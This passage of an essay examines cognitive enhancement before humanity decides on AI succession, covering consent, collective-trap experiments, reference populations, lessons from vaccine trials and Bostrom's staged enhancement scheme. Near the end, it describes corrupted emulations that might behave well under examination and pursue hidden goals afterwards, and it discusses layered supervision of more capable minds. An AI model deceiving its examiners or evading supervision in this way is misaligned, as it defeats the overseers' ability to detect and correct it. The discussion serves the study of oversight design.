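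A long reflection would need a more detailed rule that states who may consent, and "competent adults" is an incomplete answer. A woman considering a second implant decides with a mind that the first has already altered. If the first made her overconfident, she will probably say yes. Each step therefore needs fresh consent, preferably after an examination for signs of corruption. For emulation, the rule would also have to limit consent to the number of copies the person agreed to.

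The rule also has to specify what people consent to. Someone who agrees to take a drug for better memory has not agreed to become less attached to their family. The agreement should list the abilities and motives that the treatment may change, and those it must not. It should also cover record-keeping, hostile questioning and years of follow-up, because nobody could learn much from a volunteer who took the treatment but refused the tests.

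Informed consent to enhancement has limits. If L. A. Paul is right about transformative choices, volunteers cannot learn from any description what their new life will be like. Doctors can still tell them what happened to earlier recipients, including how many changed their minds about AI succession and in which direction. The figures on changed views will influence who signs up. If a treatment tends to make people favour succession, people who already support it may enrol to strengthen their side, and opponents may stay away.

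Withdrawal is simple before treatment begins and fairly simple for a drug that leaves the body in a day. For longer-lasting changes, it depends on whether anyone can undo them. Even with a perfect right to withdraw, the person deciding whether to use it has already been altered. A low withdrawal rate is therefore no better evidence that an enhancement is sound than the contentment of the people who become vampires in L. A. Paul's thought experiment. Withdrawing can also mean giving up too much, as for a surgeon who could lose her job because her hospital hired her for her implant.

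### Consent to treatment and consent to the verdict

A volunteer can accept risks to her own mind, but she cannot consent on other people's behalf to the risk that minds like hers will decide whether AI replaces humanity. Ordinary medicine rarely raises this problem, because a treatment such as a hip replacement does not change how the patient makes decisions about other people's future.

One could reply that democracies already let voters change themselves without other voters' permission, for example by going to university, converting to a new religion or taking antidepressants. This seems a good reply for mild enhancements. It is much weaker for a powerful enhancement that spreads quickly, and AI succession would be far harder to undo than an election.

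The UNESCO guide suggests a way to recognise both kinds of consent. Under the guide, employers need each worker's agreement, but they must also consult the workforce and decide jointly with it before introducing a device. A society could similarly decide in public which enhancements anyone may offer, and then leave each person free to refuse. It would have to renew that permission as uptake grew, because the public would have changed since giving it. Allowing an enhancement would not commit people to accepting its users' conclusions about succession, so the society would have to decide separately how much weight the users' votes should carry.

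### When refusing costs too much

Suppose everyone would prefer that nobody had a certain implant. A few people get it anyway and win promotions over their colleagues. The others would now do better with the implant than without it, so nearly all of them consent to it too, though they would still prefer that nobody had it.

Economists have measured a trap of this kind in social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with American college students. They asked what it would take for students to deactivate their accounts for four weeks in three situations: alone, when the researchers were also asking the other participants at their university to leave for money, and when all the participants, themselves included, would leave together. To encourage honest answers, the researchers drew cash offers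 at random and carried out some of the deactivations, so students who misstated their price risked a deal they did not want. A later account of the same work, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, gives these averages for current users:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
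| Leaving when others are also asked to leave | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

About 90% of users put a positive value on access while their peers stayed on the platform. Yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. Non-users disliked the platforms more, and 83% of those without TikTok would have paid something to have their fellow students leave it. Users who wanted a platform gone most often said they stayed for fear of missing out (76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok). The researchers did not find this pattern with navigation apps, which only 5% of respondents wanted gone.

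The experiment has some weaknesses. The students knew that the mass deactivation would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of their university. In the working-paper version, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report that students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram, so many were putting a price on an event they thought unlikely. A plain survey question also gave a milder result for TikTok, as a third of its users preferred a world without it. Students may also care more than older people about what their friends do online.

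The general lesson also applies to enhancement. Many people can use a product without being glad it exists, so a government could not infer from high uptake that its citizens had approved an enhanced society. We can learn little about enhancement from the dollar amounts, because someone who refuses an implant might lose a career, which is worse than missing gossip, but might also gain from a cure that enhanced scientists discover. Some enhancements could therefore turn out to be more like navigation apps than TikTok.

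TikTok's users could still wish that it did not exist, but an implant might remove that wish. If the same researchers then surveyed its users, they would find no trap. To find out whether people feel forced into an enhancement, researchers would have to ask them before they take it. The answers will probably change as the enhancement spreads. In the economists' model, the first people to join a platform mostly benefit from its existence, while those who join later are increasingly people who would rather it had never appeared. An enhancement could likewise be voluntary for its early users and much less so for later ones.

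A second experiment, mostly by the same economists, comes closer to enhancement. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. The parents gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI tools. The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use, and by more than 60% from the lowest level to the highest. In follow-up experiments, higher use by other teenagers did not make parents think better of the tools' quality, which suggests that they were responding to pressure rather than taking other teenagers' use as a sign of quality.

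The researchers also told some of the parents about a study in which students with unrestricted AI access later scored nearly 20% lower when tested without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effects on cognitive skills, and 57% of them would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. But they offered just as much for the subscription. In a second run, which did not mention AI's short-term benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more.

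Accurate information changed what parents wanted for everyone but barely changed what they bought themselves, which is a problem for safeguards that rely on informed consent. People might take a warning about a brain implant more seriously than one about a subscription, which they can cancel. But even if a clinic explains every risk, patients still face pressure to keep up with rivals who have already had the operation. UNESCO's ban on implicit coercion has the same problem, because often nobody is coercing them and their competitors are just working faster.

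### Letting AI agents do the competing

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed removing the reason to keep up with others by separating deliberation from competition. In his usage, deliberation includes thinking about what one wants, learning from others and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people to become whatever wins. He thought competition would be hard to pause, because that would mean halting any economic development that might give someone an advantage later. Instead, people would delegate competition to AI agents, which would earn money for them and keep them safe. People could then think at their own pace and, once they had a clearer idea of what they wanted, tell their agents how to use the influence the agents had gained.

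In an ordinary economy, a person with an implant might get a better job than a neighbour without one. If AI agents do nearly all the work, neither neighbour's own ability makes much difference to their income, so the one without the implant loses little by refusing it. Christiano wrote that being able to make a human much smarter does not mean that anyone needs to, and that people should take the process slowly. He imagined them talking, refining their norms, making small changes to their nature and raising one generation after another.

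AI agents can keep enhancement voluntary only if they reliably do what their owners want. A cautious person's agent must also gain influence about as well as an ambitious person's, or the pressure to enhance one's brain will become pressure to get a better agent. Relying on agents could also affect the decision about AI succession. Humans would keep control of the goals, but AI systems would be running most of the economy before that decision was made, and people who could no longer manage without them might find it hard to reject succession.

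Christiano recognised that persuasion is harder to delegate than work. An agent can earn its owner's living, but the owner still has to judge the arguments about succession. People who deliberate together can manipulate one another, so each has a reason to become smarter first. The people who care most about the decision would therefore still have a strong motive to enhance themselves even if everyone's income were secure. Christiano suggested that groups might separate for a while, or agree early on not to race ahead or manipulate each other, but he expected the result to be messy.

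Wei Dai doubted that deliberation could survive separation from competition, which may be why it has progressed as far as it has. He argued that present standards of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely because some societies conquered others, or because others adopted the standards to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. Without such pressure, beliefs might drift like fashions in clothing, since people hold them partly to signal something about themselves. He also asked what would motivate people to think and argue at all once AI agents had taken over the pursuit of status and careers.

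Christiano partly agreed. He called competition an important check on deliberation and found the prospect of losing it scary, although on balance he favoured decoupling the two. A community with dysfunctional habits of thought would normally lose out to others, but in a fully decoupled world it would keep its resources and could spend them on something insane. Still, he saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently. Dai had no evidence about the far future to offer, but pointed to how badly public argument had recently deteriorated, including among people he had thought sensible.

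Dai and Christiano also gave rough estimates of how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose by deliberating badly. Dai thought it was very likely more than half. Christiano guessed 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones. Competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones, so on his figures it would save roughly 5% of the future's potential value. The two estimates differ mostly because Dai and Christiano disagree about whether people will recover from bad ideas.

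Dai's objection seems weaker for AI succession than in general. Competition corrects mistakes that harm the people who make them, as when a country with bad medicine falls behind its neighbours, but a mistaken verdict on succession would harm everyone at once and leave no wiser rival to take over. Competition might still keep people in the habit of reasoning well, and Christiano's compromise could preserve some of that by allowing safe forms of competition, such as states trying to be the best place to live. This is close to MacAskill's hope for many cultures with free migration between them.

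### Why volunteers mislead

Even if decoupling worked and nobody felt any pressure, the people who chose enhancement would differ from those who did not. *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer, Tan et al., 2023) reports a survey of 6,823 Americans about, among other things, editing an embryo's genes to improve the child's chance of attending a top college. People with a bachelor's degree put their likelihood of doing so at 38% on average, and people without one at 32%. Those under 35 put it at 41%, compared with 34% for the whole sample. If people who like new technology are also keener on AI succession, volunteers will favour it before they are enhanced.

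In a hypothetical society of 1,000 people, 400 favour succession. One hundred people volunteer for an enhancement, and 60 of them are already in favour, compared with 340 of the other 900, or about 38%. After the treatment, 75 of the volunteers are in favour. A newspaper that compared enhanced people with everyone else would report 75% against 38%, and might conclude that enhancement had raised support by 37 points. Enhancement actually raised support among the volunteers by 15 points, from 60% to 75%, and the other 22 points were a difference between the two groups that existed before the treatment.

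Supporters of succession could use the larger figure to claim that cleverer people overwhelmingly agree with them, and opponents could use it to claim that the treatment brainwashes people. The real effect is smaller, but it would still matter a great deal if the enhancement spread. With 100 volunteers, it raises support in the whole society only from 40% to 41.5%. If everyone took the treatment and it moved each group by 15 points, support would reach 55%, and a majority against succession would become a majority in favour without anyone having voted to change the electorate.

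Comparing the volunteers with their own earlier opinions gives the right answer in this example only because nothing else changed their minds in the meantime. Over several years, new arguments and new AI systems would affect everyone's opinions. A better method is for researchers to accept more volunteers than they have places for, draw names at random for treatment, and put the rest on a waiting list. Both groups chose to take part, so they should start out with similar views, and outside events affect both. If support reached 75% in the treated group and 65% on the waiting list, the treatment would account for only 10 points.

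The groups need to be fairly large. With 50 people in each, and results of 75% and 60%, the 95% margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 18 points, so the treatment might have had no effect. With 500 in each, the margin falls to about 6 points. A lottery also stops the organisers from picking the people most likely to give the result they want. They could run separate draws for supporters and opponents, so that the treated group matched the wider population's 40%. But the opponents in that group would all be volunteers, and they may be easier to persuade than opponents who would not volunteer.

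That limitation matters if enhancement later spreads through competition, because reluctant latecomers may react differently from the enthusiasts who went first. People on the waiting list also know they missed out, and may buy the treatment elsewhere or adopt the opinions of enhanced friends, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The comparison ends once people on the list are treated, so studying slow changes requires a comparison with people who abstain for much longer. A lottery can show that a treatment makes people more supportive of succession, but the tests of corruption are needed to assess whether they changed their minds because they reasoned better.

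### Children

Everything so far assumes an adult who can say yes or no. But in a reflection that lasts for centuries, parents will make many of the most important choices, and within a few generations every deliberator will have had parents who could have enhanced them. UNESCO's guide covers devices but not genes. Under it, doctors may use neurotechnology to treat children, and schools may use it to help pupils with learning difficulties, but nobody should use it to improve the performance of healthy children.

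Meyer and colleagues found considerable interest in genetic methods, even for a tiny benefit. They asked people to imagine that they were already using IVF and that choosing an embryo by its genes was safe, free, and would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. On average, people said they were 43% likely to do it. Those told that nine in ten prospective parents did the same gave a figure 5 points higher than those told one in ten. The difference was 4 points for gene editing. These effects are modest and the choices were hypothetical, but the experiment on AI subscriptions found an effect in the same direction. Attitudes to reproduction can also change quickly. Most Americans objected to IVF in 1969, but more than 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF birth.

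If someone alters a child's motives before birth, the child has no earlier outlook to return to, and examiners have no earlier record to compare with the adult. Defenders of parental choice can point out that parents already shape their children's minds without consent, through schooling, language and religion, but a child raised in a religion can later compare it with others and leave. Embryo selection is slightly different, because the child would not otherwise have existed and can hardly complain of having been changed. Selection still alters the electorate, however. Edited genomes can also pass to later generations.

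Here too, a society that allowed an intervention could use a lottery to choose among the parents who applied, then compare the children of those who were chosen with the children of those who weren't. It would have to wait about twenty years before asking the children what they thought of AI succession, so this would work only in a slow reflection.

A cautious rule would let parents prevent disease and disability, forbid interventions aimed at a child's motives, and leave other enhancements until the child is old enough to choose. Nobody could then select embryos for intelligence, because that choice can't wait until the child grows up. A single country would struggle to enforce this rule. *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* notes that Singapore does not permit screening embryos for traits that depend on many genes. Parents there who want the service and can afford the trip may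 go to an American company that sells it.

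## Keeping part of the population unenhanced

A society would need a reference population to detect changes that happen too slowly for a waiting list to reveal. The people in it would stay unenhanced for decades so that others could compare the enhanced with them or rely on them as a check.

An unenhanced population could serve three purposes. The simplest is measurement. Researchers could ask enhanced and unenhanced people the same questions every few years and see where their answers differ. The population could also preserve a way of judging, so that if enhanced people came to suspect they had gone wrong, they could consult people who still cared about the things the enhanced had stopped caring about. Finally, it could hold the power to stop or delay AI succession.

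A group that does one of these jobs well may be useless for another. Suppose a country of 50 million people draws 2,000 volunteers by lot and asks them to stay unenhanced. They would be a good group for measurement, but they would preserve little, because they would live among enhanced neighbours and send their children to enhanced teachers. They would also hold only 0.004% of the votes. The law could give them a veto, but they would then become the most heavily lobbied people in the country, and their opinions would no longer show what ordinary unenhanced people think. A province of ten million that rejected enhancement on principle could defend itself much better in politics, but it would make a poor baseline, because its people differed from everyone else before anyone was enhanced.

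### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a reference population seems to appear mainly in fiction, or as an inference from proposals about something else. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), humanity has split into several kinds. According to the newsletter Sharpen Your Axe, people who still have biological bodies include "statics", who keep the genes that evolution gave them, and "exuberants", who have altered theirs in various ways. Egan also describes "bridgers", who form chains of intermediaries so that groups too different to understand each other can still communicate. Bridgers would be useful in a long reflection, but statics are closer to a reference population because bridgers have modified themselves to do their work.

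The commenter who recommended small steps under *The Long (Self-)Correction* made a related suggestion, that humanity might commit itself now to staying close to the values of 2026. The commenter reasoned that if nearly everyone later adopted values that people in 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology had probably taken over. The commenter also acknowledged the objection that earlier civilisations would have used the same rule to lock in the worship of God and the obedience of wives. An unenhanced population is less rigid than a written list of values, because its members can keep changing their minds. Another commenter, under *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, imagined older versions of a mind advising newer ones, which would serve a similar purpose for one person with stored copies.

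### How many people measurement takes

Suppose that half of the unenhanced support AI succession, and that researchers want to know whether an enhancement raises support to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size if it is real. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

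n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With 0.50 and 0.55, the sum is

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

The researchers therefore need about 1,560 enhanced people and 1,560 unenhanced people. Smaller shifts require much larger groups. About 385 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60%, but detecting a rise from 50% to 52%, which could still decide a close vote, would take about 9,800 in each group.

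These figures assume that each person's opinion is independent of the others'. Neighbours influence one another, so researchers learn less from a hundred people in one village than from a hundred strangers. If both groups consisted of communities of 100, and 2% of the variation in opinion lay between communities, the researchers would need about three times as many people, or roughly 4,650 in each group. A reference population that lives together to preserve a way of judging must therefore be larger if it is also to serve as a baseline. Even so, a few thousand people are enough for a country of any size.

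### What a difference does not show

Even if a lottery decided who received the enhancement, a gap of 55% to 50% between the two groups would not mean that the enhancement had corrupted anyone. The unenhanced have every flaw on Wei Dai's list, and they may have failed to follow an argument that the enhanced understood. Similarly, if an experimenter had taught half of a medieval village to read, the readers would probably have drifted towards unusual religious opinions, but this would not have shown which half was right.

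A difference in opinion between enhanced and unenhanced people is mainly a reason to investigate. Researchers could take the arguments that enhanced people give for succession, explain them slowly to part of the reference population along with the best objections, and see whether opinion moves. If it moves most of the way to 55%, the arguments alone could explain the change, though skilled persuasion might have the same effect. If it doesn't move at all, either the arguments are too hard for unenhanced people to follow or the treatment itself changed enhanced people's minds. Only the second would be corruption, and researchers couldn't tell from the survey which had happened.

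Finding no difference between the groups would not be very reassuring either. An enhancement might push some people towards succession and as many others away from it, leaving the average unchanged. The unenhanced might also have copied the opinions of the enhanced, so that both groups changed together.

### The vaccine trials that lost their control groups

A reference population can disappear quickly if what it goes without turns out to be valuable. This happened in the COVID-19 vaccine trials. *Long-Term Safety and Immunogenicity of AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19)* (Shoemaker, Soboleva et al., 2024) covers AstraZeneca's trial through to its end. The trial enrolled 32,450 adults in the United States, Chile and Peru between August 2020 and January 2021. Researchers randomly gave two-thirds of them the vaccine and one-third a saltwater placebo, and neither the participants nor the staff knew who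 had received which. The researchers planned to follow both groups for two years. But when participants became eligible for an authorised vaccine outside the trial, the researchers told them which injection they had received, so that they could decide whether to take the authorised vaccine.

Within six months, 76% of the placebo group had taken a vaccine outside the trial, and by the end 84% had. Only 335 of the 10,816 people in that group provided two full years of data without an outside vaccine. The researchers could no longer compare the groups formally and dropped their planned calculation of the vaccine's long-term efficacy. They found no new safety problems among vaccinated people, but for the later months they had no comparable unvaccinated group to show how often the same illnesses would have occurred without the vaccine.

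Moderna offered its vaccine to its own placebo group after American regulators authorised it for emergency use in December 2020. Baden, El Sahly and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*, report that 12,649 people in the group received it. That is about 83% of the original placebo group, which *COVID-19 Outbreak Management and Vaccination Strategy in The United States of America* puts at 15,170. Doshi (2021), in *Covid-19 vaccines*, quotes Moderna's figure of 98%, which presumably leaves out people who had already quit the trial.

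The few people who remain untreated after everyone else has taken a treatment can be worse than no control group. After Moderna offered boosters to everyone in its COVID-19 vaccine trial, researchers could by the spring of 2022 compare about 15,000 boosted participants with 670 who had not taken one. The boosted group had 30.8 cases of COVID-19 per 1,000 person-months and the others had 10.3, as if the booster had tripled the risk. Baden and colleagues warn against that conclusion, because the groups were not assigned at random and some unboosted participants may have stopped reporting their illnesses. The last unenhanced people in an enhanced society might mislead researchers in the same way. They would be the most stubborn, the most isolated or the hardest to reach, and researchers could easily mistake their peculiarities for ordinary human traits.

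Crossover also increases the sample size needed. Suppose an enhancement raises support for succession by five percentage points, but 84% of the reference population eventually takes it and responds as everyone else did. If researchers compare the groups as originally drawn, they will see a difference of only 0.8 points. To detect it, they would need about 61,000 people in each group instead of 1,560.

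The 84% may be too pessimistic as a forecast. The placebo volunteers had joined during a deadly pandemic and had never agreed to go without a vaccine for decades. People who joined a reference population would know what they were giving up. But they would face pressure to keep up with enhanced rivals throughout their careers.

### Keeping a comparison after people cross over

Specialists foresaw the problem but disagreed about how far trials could preserve their placebo groups. Krause, Fleming and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo-Controlled Trials of Covid-19 Vaccines*, argued for continuing to follow people on placebo. Rid, Lipsitch and Miller (2020), in *The Ethics of Continuing Placebo in SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine Trials*, proposed that while vaccine was scarce, trials should offer it only to placebo participants who would already be eligible for it outside the trial. The epidemiologist Steven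 Goodman, advising the American regulator, doubted that anyone could keep a control group for long. In his slides, *Considerations for placebo-controlled trial design if an unlicensed vaccine becomes available*, he warned that participants denied a widely available vaccine would lose trust and leave, and that some could take an antibody test to find out which injection they had received.

Goodman favoured a blinded crossover, which Follmann, Fintzi and colleagues (2020) had worked out in detail in *Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover*. On a set date, everyone receives a second course of injections, with the placebo group getting the vaccine and the vaccine group getting the placebo. Nobody learns the order. The trial then compares early with late vaccination.

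In the paper's example, the first period produces 25 cases in the vaccinated group and 125 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevents 80% of cases. The placebo group is then vaccinated, and in the second period the group vaccinated early has 41 cases and the group vaccinated late has 39. If the vaccine protects the late group as well as it first protected the early group, those 39 cases are a fifth of the 195 that an untreated group would have had. Compared with 195, the early group's 41 cases imply that the vaccine still prevents 79%. If the early group had 53 cases and the late group 9, the same calculation would give 45 cases in an untreated group, fewer than the early group's 53, which would mean the vaccine had become slightly harmful.

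A blinded crossover can detect fading vaccine protection quite well, but Follmann and colleagues found it much worse than an ordinary trial at detecting harm that appears late. Doshi reports that the vaccine companies called it onerous. Neither AstraZeneca nor Moderna used it, but Novavax did, in a trial that *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes as the only one in its American network to do so.

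A society could stagger enhancement in a similar way, by drawing lots for who receives it this year and who receives it in fifteen years. If the early group had drifted further towards succession than the late group once both were enhanced, the drift would probably be a slow effect of the treatment. Blinding would rarely work, because people would notice that they could think faster. The method also depends on the late group responding as the early group did at first, which might not happen after fifteen years of new arguments and new AI systems.

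Goodman also suggested testing each new vaccine against one already in use. Researchers could likewise compare a new implant with an older one whose effects they knew. They could still do this after the last unenhanced person had died. But if every generation of implants slightly weakened people's concern for outsiders, each would look almost as good as the one before, and researchers could miss the total decline.

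### Drift, contact and dependence

A reference population can also become a less reliable baseline without anyone taking an enhancement. Its members will have children, read new books and adopt new fashions, so the unenhanced people of 2226 will not think like those of 2026. If they live apart from the enhanced, this drift adds to the difference between the groups, which then no longer measures only the effect of enhancement. Sharing schools and newspapers reduces this problem because the same fashions affect both groups. But the unenhanced then pick up opinions from enhanced teachers and friends, so the difference understates the effect.

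The environment may also change people who are never enhanced. In Kaas's short story *Baseline Drift* (2026), an Institute for Human Reference sets out to define the normal human and discovers that its "unmodified" volunteers are improving faster than people on standard cognitive drugs. The volunteers are untreated, but they have lived with fortified food, cleaner air and lighting tuned to their sleep. The institute advertises for untouched humans and finds none. It tries simulating them instead, concludes that an unmodified baseline no longer has scientific meaning, and closes. Medical researchers start comparing each person with their own past, which would reveal sudden changes but miss the slow ones that a reference population is meant to detect.

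Depending on enhanced people would do the most damage to the unenhanced group's power. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, gives a rough idea of how fast this dependence could grow. Millidge supposes that companies can one day select embryos on a huge scale, gestate them in artificial wombs and produce a person of extreme intelligence for about $100,000. Investing a trillion dollars, an amount comparable to spending on AI data centres, would then produce about ten million such people a year, roughly the number of annual births in China. He thinks society would come to rely on them for its intellectual and economic dynamism, and soon depend on their decisions. He also expects this to take at least 40 years, which leaves time to prepare.

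*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that enhanced people would pose no major alignment problem because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as the rest of us. This may be right about their intentions, but an unenhanced community whose doctors, engineers and bankers were all enhanced would find it hard to oppose them even if they were kind. The community might not understand a treaty it was voting on, or be able to run its own power stations if the vote went badly. In the novel *Diaspora*, as the SF Encyclopedia recounts, a cosmic disaster destroys the minority who chose to stay in the flesh on Earth. Software minds try to warn them, but some of the humans suspect a trick and have no good way to check.

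### What isolation can protect

Isolation seems to prevent contact and dependence, and a few governments already practise a form of it. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants have often driven visitors away with arrows. Since 1987, Brazil's policy has been to leave isolated peoples in the Amazon alone unless their survival is at risk. The main reasons are respect for the groups' apparent wishes and fear of disease, because infections from earlier contacts killed many of their members, who had little immunity.

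The policy has helped some of these peoples keep their way of life, but it gives them no voice in wider decisions. Nobody asks the Sentinelese about shipping, climate policy or nuclear weapons, all of which could affect them, and they don't know that these decisions are being made. Similarly, an isolated reference population could show later generations how unenhanced people lived, but it could hardly stop a proposal for AI succession, because its members wouldn't know about it.

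Isolated peoples also rely on outsiders to guard their boundaries. In Brazil, loggers and miners have repeatedly entered protected land, and enforcement has varied from one government to the next. An isolated reference population would likewise depend on the enhanced majority it was supposed to check. Its isolation would also be harder to justify, because it would stay apart largely for the benefit of others, whereas governments leave the Sentinelese alone for the islanders' sake.

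### Fairness to those who go without

Medical ethics permits some sacrifices of this kind. Wendler, Ochoa and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 vaccine trial ethics once we have efficacious vaccines*, argued that researchers could sometimes keep people on placebo after a vaccine had proved effective, if the data were valuable and impossible to get with less risk, and if the added risk of serious harm was small. Researchers would also have to tell participants about the vaccine, ask for their consent again and let them leave. They should usually offer the vaccine to people at high risk of severe disease.

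Goodman estimated that in late 2020, going six months without the vaccine raised an average American's risk of death by at most about one in 1,000 and of serious illness by at most about one in 200. He judged this low enough to make placebo trials permissible, though perhaps impossible to run. Someone who went without a powerful enhancement for life might lose their profession, decades of health or the ability to follow public debate, which would be very hard to call a small added risk. A fair scheme would at least give members every ordinary medical treatment, including dementia treatments that also sharpened healthy minds. This would make the group a less reliable baseline, but a society could hardly claim to be reflecting well if it withheld dementia treatment to protect a survey.

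One argument for keeping part of the population unenhanced is that its members would be no worse off than people are today. Another is that societies already impose burdens such as jury service, but jury service lasts only weeks and falls on nearly everyone. Philosophers who favour enhancement would object more strongly. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the transhumanist position that enhancements should be widely available and that parents should normally have the right to choose them for their children.

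Children are the hardest case, because they cannot volunteer. In Kaas's story, scientists propose to raise children from old frozen embryos in sealed environments, with pre-industrial diets and no screens, until the plan leaks and the government drops it. A real society would more likely face a milder case, in which parents refuse enhancement and want their children to do the same. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade to protect their religious way of life. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the court should have heard what the children wanted. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices the child could make when grown.

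Feinberg's principle supports leaving most enhancement until adulthood, but some enhancements can't wait that long. An eighteen-year-old who leaves the reference population can get an implant, but it is too late to have had their genome edited before birth. If the whole society delayed enhancement until adulthood, every new adult would be unenhanced, and the reference population could recruit some of them each year without relying on its members' children. The recruits would have grown up among enhanced people, so this would work better for measurement than for preserving an older way of judging.

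### Choosing a design

The right design depends on the job, which is a reason to keep separate groups instead of asking one group to do everything.

| | Measurement | Preserving a way of judging | Holding power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1,560 in each group for a five-point shift, plus a margin for people who leave | Enough families to run schools, courts and newspapers for generations | Enough people and property to matter, or fixed legal rights |
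| Selection | Lottery among volunteers | Whole communities that want the role | Everyone who stays unenhanced |
| Rotation | None until a comparison ends | Slow replacement by children and newcomers | Frequent for representatives, none for members |
| Isolation | Little, so that both groups share the same culture | Partial | None |
| Compensation | Pay for time and lost earnings | Money for shared institutions | An income that enhanced voters cannot cut |
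| Right of exit | Free, with continued surveys of those who leave | Free, with help to start elsewhere | Free, but leavers give up any special vote |

Rotation is the fairest way to share the burden of serving as an unenhanced comparison group. Each person might serve for fifteen years and then have guaranteed access to enhancement, which is a much smaller sacrifice than serving for life. But fifteen years is too short to detect an effect that takes forty years to appear, so a few volunteers would have to serve much longer. Rotation would also weaken an unenhanced group that held power, because members who expected to be enhanced soon would have less reason to resist the enhanced. That group could supply people for small panels of unenhanced reviewers, but its own members should serve long terms.

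Paying people to stay unenhanced can skew who joins the group. If the payment is low, only committed opponents of enhancement will join, but if it is high, poor people may join because they cannot afford to refuse. The rest of society would then be buying its safeguard from the people with the fewest alternatives. Payments to parents should not depend on whether their children stay unenhanced, because that would give parents a financial reason to keep them that way.

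Members must be free to leave the unenhanced population, even though departures could destroy it. If 1% of members left each year and nobody replaced them, about 37% would remain after a century, even without counting deaths, and those who remained would be unusually hostile to enhancement. Forbidding departure would hold volunteers against their will. A better rule would set a minimum size in advance and halt new enhancements, and any decision in favour of AI succession, whenever the population fell below it. Enhanced people would then have a reason to make unenhanced life worth choosing, and could not get their way by waiting for the unenhanced to disappear. Members could exploit the rule by threatening to leave unless they received more money, so the society would need other people willing to take their places.

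## Enhancing in small steps under review

A reference population can show what an enhancement does over several decades, but a society has to decide much sooner whether to let more people have it. The fullest proposal for making these decisions is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of AI far cleverer than humans. In a passage called "Institution design", Bostrom imagines developers building a superintelligence out of emulations, rather than a society in a long reflection. The developers start with emulations whose motives they trust, and want to make them more capable without corrupting those motives.

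### Bostrom's procedure

The project would proceed as follows.

1. It gives a new enhancement to a small group of emulations and to nobody else.
2. A panel of their peers who have not had that enhancement studies the effects.
3. If the panel is satisfied that the enhancement does not corrupt people, the project extends it to the others.
4. If the panel finds corruption, the affected emulations receive no further enhancements and take no part in key decisions, at least until the project has advanced far enough to readmit them safely. In a note, Bostrom adds that the project could also pause them, delete them or return them to an earlier state.
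5. Some of the original emulations stay unmodified. They go on reviewing the others, including those who passed their first review and have had several enhancements since.

Suppose the project has 1,000 emulations and gives 20 of them a better memory. If the treatment makes those 20 callous or power-hungry, they may have gained some ability, but the other 980 still outnumber them and hold all the important posts. The reviewers are only slightly less capable than the people they review, so they can follow most of what those people do. By repeating the process, the project hopes to achieve large enhancements without ever asking anyone to judge a mind much cleverer than their own.

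A panel with no unmodified members could share the fault it was looking for. By the tenth enhancement, the reviewers will have had the previous nine. If the fourth made everyone slightly less honest, the reviewers will be slightly less honest too, and they may see a dishonest answer from someone in the newest group as normal.

### Supervisors who are less capable than their subordinates

Emulations can plan, so a corrupted one might behave well during its examination and pursue its real goals afterwards. Bostrom therefore wants the testing to continue indefinitely. He suggests a hierarchy in which each layer of supervisors watches a somewhat more capable layer. The project's human owners have the most power and the least ability. He compares the person in charge to a demented king whose incompetent court oversees the mediocre officials who govern a capable people.

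In his example, each layer has half as many members as the layer it watches. If the 1,000 most capable emulations do the project's work, 500 supervisors watch them, 250 watch those supervisors, and 125 watch the 250. The total number of supervisors grows from 500 to 750 and then to 875. Every new layer closes half of the remaining distance to 1,000, so the total approaches 1,000 but never exceeds it. For N workers and k layers of supervisors,

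N/2 + N/4 + … + N/2ᵏ = N × (1 − 1/2ᵏ) < N.

Supervision therefore at most doubles the population, however many layers there are. A real project would round to whole supervisors. If it rounds down, it reaches a single supervisor at the ninth layer and has 994 in all.

The number of supervisors needed depends heavily on the ratio of supervisors to subordinates at each layer. With one supervisor for every ten subordinates, the total stays below about 11% of the number of workers. With two for every three, it can reach 200%. With one for every subordinate, the total has no limit, because if there are 1,000 workers, each layer adds another 1,000 supervisors.

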